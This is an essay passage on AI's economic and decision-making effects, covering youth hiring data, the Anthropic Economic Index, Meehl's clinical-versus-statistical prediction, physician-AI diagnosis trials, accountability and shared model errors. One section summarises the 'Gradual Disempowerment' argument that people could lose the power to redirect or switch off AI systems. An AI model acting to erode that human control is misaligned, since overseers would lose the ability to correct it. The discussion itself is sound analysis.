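Acemoglu and other co-authors have modelled a broader danger that they call knowledge collapse. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, a doctor who investigates why a treatment failed may publish the answer for other doctors to use. If AI gives her advice that is good enough for her patient, she has less reason to investigate. Relying on AI may be sensible for each person, but shared knowledge can shrink until everyone makes worse decisions. In this model, more accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run.

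These models show how the harm could happen, but their assumptions largely determine its size. They leave out or simplify the possibility that AI itself will teach people or produce new knowledge.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

If firms are replacing trainees with AI, they should be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in American payroll records up to June 2026. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

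Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The researchers report a gap of 19 per cent, which is how far employment in the exposed groups fell relative to the others. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

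The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This is what we would expect from the trainee example. Base pay changed little, although the records don't include bonuses or shares.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. In occupations where use that automated work was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Use that complemented workers had no significant association with young people's employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers aged 41 and over.

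SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are several other explanations.

Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the groups most and least exposed to AI. Google economists blamed rising interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). However, the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and adjusting for interest rates left the gap almost unchanged.

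Remote work may lead firms to hire fewer beginners because it is hard to train them at a distance. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. This is the most direct challenge to the result, but the link remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data.

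Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates' prospects. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the difference from 18 points to 9. In another sample it fell from 19 to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI is replacing knowledge that people learn at university.

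Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It later fell by about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

The payroll sample also has relatively many large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a national survey, and the survey gap could have been zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, so the problem may be concentrated in office work.

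These checks make it less likely that interest rates are the main cause, but education and remote work remain serious possibilities. The records also can't show whether the young people these firms didn't hire learned the same skills elsewhere.

### What counts as augmenting use?

The figures on automated and complementary use come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Claude itself analyses anonymised conversations, matches them to the tasks of different occupations and labels them as automation, augmentation or neither. Asking for a finished report and accepting the result looks like automation, while working through several drafts with Claude looks like augmentation.

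Anthropic (2026) reports that the share of augmenting use rose slightly in February 2026 compared with its earlier reports. It rose both in Claude's own app and in software that connects to Claude directly, which is how many firms build Claude into their products.

This is mildly encouraging, but the labels only describe how someone works with Claude. They don't measure whether she decides better or what happens to her colleagues. The senior lawyer who goes through several drafts with Claude would count as an augmenting user even if her firm then stopped hiring juniors. Someone who spends an afternoon checking and rewriting a draft would still count as automating the task if she had asked Claude for the complete draft in one message. The index also covers only one company's AI, and an AI does the labelling.

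Anthropic (2026) has since started to label what each conversation produces and to survey users about how AI is changing their work. The survey could show some of what happens after a conversation ends. But to learn whether firms are choosing augmentation, researchers would need to link AI use to hiring, pay and training inside the same firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because their payroll records do not identify the firms.

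### What governments could change

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy, including stronger competition law and a greater say for workers. Gans objects that the list has no clear connection to a market failure. His objection is fair for some of the policies, but less so for those that would change firms' calculations about trainees.

The top American federal tax rate in 2021 was 37 per cent on pay and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Employers also pay payroll taxes on their staff but not on their software. Brynjolfsson wants to reduce this difference between taxes on labour and capital, as do Acemoglu and colleagues. Officials would not have to judge which tools are good for workers. But a tax change would be a blunt way to encourage training. If it made the trainee 4 cheaper, AI would still save the firm 16, more than the 15 it expects to gain from training her. A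 higher tax on software would also fall on tools that help people, such as the software that marks polyps.

**Training subsidies.** A payment of 6 would be enough to make the law firm train her, and society would gain 30. Some of the money would go to firms that would have trained people anyway. If seven in every ten trainees would have been trained without the subsidy, the government would spend 60 to gain three extra experts, or 20 each, which would still be worthwhile in this example. Firms might also relabel ordinary work as training, so the government could make part of the payment depend on whether trainees can later do the job, including without AI. Of the four policies, this one deals most directly with the problem in the example.

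Governments can also encourage tools that help people through what they buy. In the United States, public insurance pays for about 43 per cent of health spending, and public money pays for 92 per cent of spending on schools. Federal incentives and penalties helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10 per cent to nearly all of them in less than a decade. A public hospital could require evidence that doctors decide better with a tool than without it, and that trainees who use it still learn to work alone. This would reward tools for helping people work better, rather than just for keeping people employed. But it requires officials who can assess AI, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the American government has too few of them. They suggest competitions in which several developers try to meet the same goal, so that officials do not have to choose a winner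 in advance.

Many licensing laws allow only doctors to do certain tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues would loosen these laws so that nurses, for instance, could do more diagnosis and treatment with AI's help. Patients might get cheaper care and nurses better jobs, but doctors would face more competition. The change is not unambiguously pro-worker by the table's classification, and Gans remarks that doctors would hardly see it as pro-worker.

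Licensing can also work in the opposite direction. California's new law against replacing a licensed professional's judgement with AI limits what hospitals can automate, even where automation would save money. The law may protect jobs and some of the practice trainees need. But it could also make care more expensive, and it does not ensure that the professional decides better than the AI would have.

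## If AI judges more accurately, why leave the decision with people?

A law that reserves a decision for doctors protects patients only if doctors decide at least as well as the software would. Suppose 10,000 patients have a dangerous blood clot. Software alone would miss 300 of the clots. Doctors who see its answers and make the final decision would miss 500, because they would overrule it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If one in ten missed clots is fatal, 20 more patients would die with doctors making the decision.

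The case for delegating decisions to AI rests on three premises:

1. AI decides better by the measure that matters, which counts each error by the harm it does.
2. People can't tell well enough when the AI is wrong to improve on it.
3. The patients who would suffer from the extra errors have not agreed to bear them.

If all three premises hold, a doctor who insists on deciding puts her own role ahead of her patients. The second premise often holds, since people working with AI have on average done worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

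### Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a version of this case in 1954, when a statistical rule was usually a table or a simple sum. He concluded that a statistical rule would never do worse than an expert under certain conditions, which Recht (2025) sets out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The question must have only a few possible answers, the expert and the rule must have the same machine-readable data, and we must judge both by their average results.

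His earliest example came from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess rated men seeking parole 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as their age, their offence and whether they had held a job, then added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists.

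| | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

The sum roughly matched each psychiatrist at his best. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and also found that mechanical methods were more accurate, by about 10 per cent on average. According to Recht, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46 per cent of their 136 comparisons, the two were close in 48 per cent, and the expert was clearly better in less than 6 per cent.

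Recht shows why this is almost bound to happen. Take 100 men with identical records, 30 of whom will reoffend. Nothing in the data separates them, so a method that uses only the data must give them all the same probability, *p*. One common scoring method, the Brier score, charges (1 − *p*)² for each man who reoffends and *p*² for each man who doesn't. The average penalty is

0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

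which is lowest when *p* is 0.3, the group's actual rate. Other scoring methods may reward a different answer, but the best answer still depends only on that rate. An expert can match a rule that knows the rate, but can't beat it without information the rule lacks.

Experts sometimes have relevant information that a statistical prediction leaves out. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 per cent. Meehl proposed counting how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right, and ignoring her exceptions if they are wrong too often, however sure she feels.

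Recht calls the contest rigged because asking multiple-choice questions and scoring the answers on average already favours the rule. Rules also go out of date as the population changes, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Meehl himself thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, but this is a weaker argument for experts now that language models can read a doctor's notes and suggest diagnoses without a list of options.

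### The rise and decline of chess teams

For a while, people working with computers seemed to have better prospects in chess. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because the amateurs were better at using several programs together.

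Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use programs, nearly all games between top players now end in draws, so players have little room to contribute and it is hard to tell whether they still do. A person and a machine together may have an advantage over the machine alone only as long as the machine has weaknesses that people can recognise. Chess is a narrow test, though, because its rules already define what counts as winning.

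### AI compared with physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's 2024 o1 models with hundreds of physicians. (A different Brodeur studied teams assessing research.) In the most realistic test, o1 and two experienced physicians read the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from AI. The table shows how often o1 and each of the first two physicians found the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

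| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients first arrived and there was least information, o1 was right about nine more of them than the better physician. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two patients, which chance could explain. The physicians and o1 had only text, so they couldn't see how ill a patient looked. They were also giving second opinions, whereas an emergency doctor's most urgent decisions are often whom to treat first and where to send them. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), nobody involved in the study thinks it supports replacing doctors.

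Microsoft has reported a larger gap, with its diagnostic system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). But the comparison took place in a controlled simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026).

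These results do not show that doctors do best with AI's help. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, did the same with 92 physicians who had to decide how to manage a patient's care. Brodeur and colleagues later gave o1-preview the same cases. These are the median scores out of 100:

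| | Diagnosis | Managing care |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74 | 34 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-4 alone | 92 | 42 |
| o1-preview alone | 97 | 89 |

GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses, although it did far better alone than they did with it. However, there were only six diagnosis cases and five on managing care, and o1-preview's lead over the physicians in diagnosis was not statistically significant.

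A newer trial, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), used harder cases, drawn from 100 real requests by general physicians for a specialist's advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they could do. Then 101 American physicians wrote plans for some of these patients. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below many AI systems alone. They often left out valuable suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made.

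Wu and colleagues calculate that combined plans that included those suggestions would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI. But a physician could achieve this only if she could tell the valuable suggestions from the rest, and according to the second premise, she can't.

Whether AI judges more accurately depends on which AI a hospital uses. Across the systems that Wu and colleagues tested, following the advice risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as not mentioning a necessary test. These comparisons also graded written answers, not what happened to patients.

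### Who chooses the goal?

Even a perfect diagnosis leaves open what to do about it. An argument for human decision starts from that gap:

1. The right choice depends on how bad each outcome would be, as well as how likely it is.
2. More accurate knowledge of the facts doesn't settle how bad an outcome would be for the person who has to live with it.
3. That person has the best claim to settle it.

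On this view, AI's accuracy is a reason to let it inform the patient, but not to let it choose for her. However, AI can also learn what people want, as the simulations of survey respondents partly showed. A system that knew a patient well might pursue her aims more faithfully than her doctor would.

Predicting a choice is different from making it. Even if a poll could predict an election almost perfectly, we would still hold the election, because the votes give the winner the right to govern and voters can change their minds until they vote. A patient may also find out what she wants only when she has to choose. This argument works for people who decide for themselves, but it is much weaker when a doctor or relative decides on a patient's behalf, because they are also predicting what she wants.

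### Who answers for the decision?

People who make decisions about others also owe them something:

1. Whoever seriously harms someone by a decision owes him reasons, a chance to dispute them, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.
2. An AI can produce reasons, but it can't owe anyone a remedy.
3. A person should therefore make the decision.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Institutions already answer for machines. If a faulty pump gives a patient too much of a drug, the hospital can investigate, apologise and pay compensation, even though nobody chose the dose. It could answer for diagnostic software in the same way. It may do so better than one doctor could, because it has the records of every case and the power to replace the software.

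For this to work, the hospital must be able to explain the decision in the patient's case, and somebody there must have the authority to reverse it. Otherwise the patient gets a form letter, and the nearest employee may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision they had little control over. The argument therefore supports a right to have a person reconsider a decision more than it supports a rule that a person must make every initial decision.

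A related objection is that AI shouldn't decide because it faces no consequences. This could mean that whoever decides must personally lose something if the decision goes badly, or only that others must be able to hold someone accountable.

Few professionals would qualify to make decisions if they had to bear the losses from their mistakes. A surgeon isn't injured when an operation goes wrong, and a judge doesn't serve the sentences she imposes. Courts even disqualify judges who have a personal stake in a case. Fear of loss can also distort decisions. Newspapers may blame a judge if she releases a man who then kills someone, but no one will know if she detains ten men who would have harmed nobody. A judge who fears more for her reputation will therefore detain more harmless people.

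Unlike professionals, patients live or die with the result. Personal loss is therefore a reason to leave decisions with the people they affect, but only a weak reason to leave them with professionals. For decisions that professionals would otherwise make, it is enough that others can hold to account someone who had the power and knowledge to prevent the harm, which may be the hospital that chose the software.

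### Many copies of one mistake

People can also protect one another from an error that every copy of a model makes. Suppose 1,000 patients across a country have the same new drug reaction. If their doctors work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing it, they will miss about 100 cases, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose every hospital uses the same AI, which has a 5 per cent chance of missing all 1,000 cases because of a blind spot and otherwise misses none.

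The AI misses 50 cases on average, half as many as the doctors. But if it has the blind spot, nobody diagnoses the reaction, so nobody learns that the drug causes it. If doctors made the diagnoses, the 900 or so who recognised the reaction could warn the others. A country might reasonably accept a somewhat worse average to avoid the risk of missing every case.

This argument holds only if doctors can recognise the reaction and reach their own view before they see the AI's. A thousand doctors who all defer to one model add no variety to its judgements. A model from another developer might be a cheaper check than a person, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so a hospital would have to measure whether the two models make different mistakes.

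People can also check an AI without deciding every case. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a fault affects one scan in 500, and a radiologist would recognise it 70 per cent of the time. A sample of about 2,100 scans would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. That sample would be easy for a national screening programme to read but too large for a small clinic.

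### The power to change course

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the combined effect of many handovers, each of which may look sensible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
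2. Once AI can do that work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't.
3. As these systems need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to object.
4. Losses in one area make others worse. For example, firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

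If a government came to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, it would have less reason to care what its citizens want, and strikes would no longer threaten it. People might grow richer while losing influence, but in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food, and humanity could die out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI plotting to take power. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

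Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the conflict and organised resistance that new technology often provokes. He borrows the historian Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. A widespread belief that AI is about to displace people could cause a revolt before any displacement happens, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it. California's law on automated dismissals is a modest example of such resistance.

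Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They think people may notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, because the pressure comes from several sources at once. Jedlička's criticism makes the outcome they describe less certain, but it isn't very reassuring, since he expects serious conflict. Resistance may work best while employers and governments still need people, which is a reason not to delay it.

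However, the argument doesn't help much with individual decisions, because humanity's future influence hardly depends on whether a radiologist or a program reads one hospital's scans. It depends much more on who can change the program's aims or switch it off, and on whether enough people still know how to do the work without it. A society could delegate millions of routine decisions without losing that control or knowledge, and requiring people to sign off on those decisions wouldn't guarantee that it kept either.

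### Three decisions

The four arguments apply with different force to reading a scan, choosing treatment at the end of life, and sentencing an offender.

| | Reading a scan | End-of-life treatment | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer to check against? | Usually, after tests or time | No, it depends on the patient | Only for parts, such as whether he reoffends |
| Who lives with the result? | The patient | The patient and her family | The offender, victims and the public |
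| Who should decide? | AI, if trials show that patients do better | The patient, or someone she trusts | A judge |
| What should the other contribute? | People set the threshold, check samples and handle complaints | AI forecasts the results of each option | AI forecasts risks and points out unusual sentences |

Reading a scan comes closest to Meehl's conditions. Value judgments enter mainly in setting the threshold, which people can do openly beforehand, and a hospital can answer for the software's mistakes. The remaining danger is a shared error, which independent readings of a sample can address. The evidence doesn't yet justify removing every human reader. In the large Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, at least one radiologist still read every scan.

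Past predictions are also a reason for caution. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would soon displace radiologists. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Theo Zanos of Northwell Health replies that "today we are lacking radiologists more than ever". But a shortage also strengthens the case for delegating decisions to AI, because scans may otherwise go unread for weeks.

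At the end of life, the patient's values matter most. Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that a ventilator gives a woman of 88 a 30 per cent chance of going home, and that if she doesn't go home, she will spend her last weeks in intensive care. She might refuse the ventilator while another patient with the same forecast accepts it, and neither would be mistaken.

If she is unconscious, her daughter has to estimate what she would want, and an AI might do that more accurately. The daughter should then take its estimate seriously. But she may still know something the AI doesn't, such as what her mother said last week, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Her mother may also have wanted her to decide, even if her decision would be less accurate. An AI acting for her mother would have to respect that wish along with her other aims.

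Sentencing differs from both because the state deliberately imposes a harm. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not determine the sentence, since judges also consider what the offender deserves, whether he can reform and what might deter others. The data are also weak, because court records cover only people the police caught and can't show what men in prison would have done outside.

An offender might also object to a sentence based on what other people with similar records did. The psychologist Gordon Allport raised this kind of objection in 1942, and Recht quotes it beside a reply by the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who pointed out that anyone who learns from experience judges new cases by old ones. A judge does this too, but she can hear the offender's account, change her mind, and give reasons that he can challenge on appeal. If the sentence is much longer than her usual one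 for similar offences, software could then show her this and prompt her to explain the difference.

The state owes a prisoner more when it keeps him locked up than when it lets him go, so parole might allow more automation in granting release than in refusing it. A board could automatically release men like the 68 in Burgess's study and require a hearing before it refused anyone else. One of those 68 men offended again, and the board would have to answer to his victim for adopting the rule.
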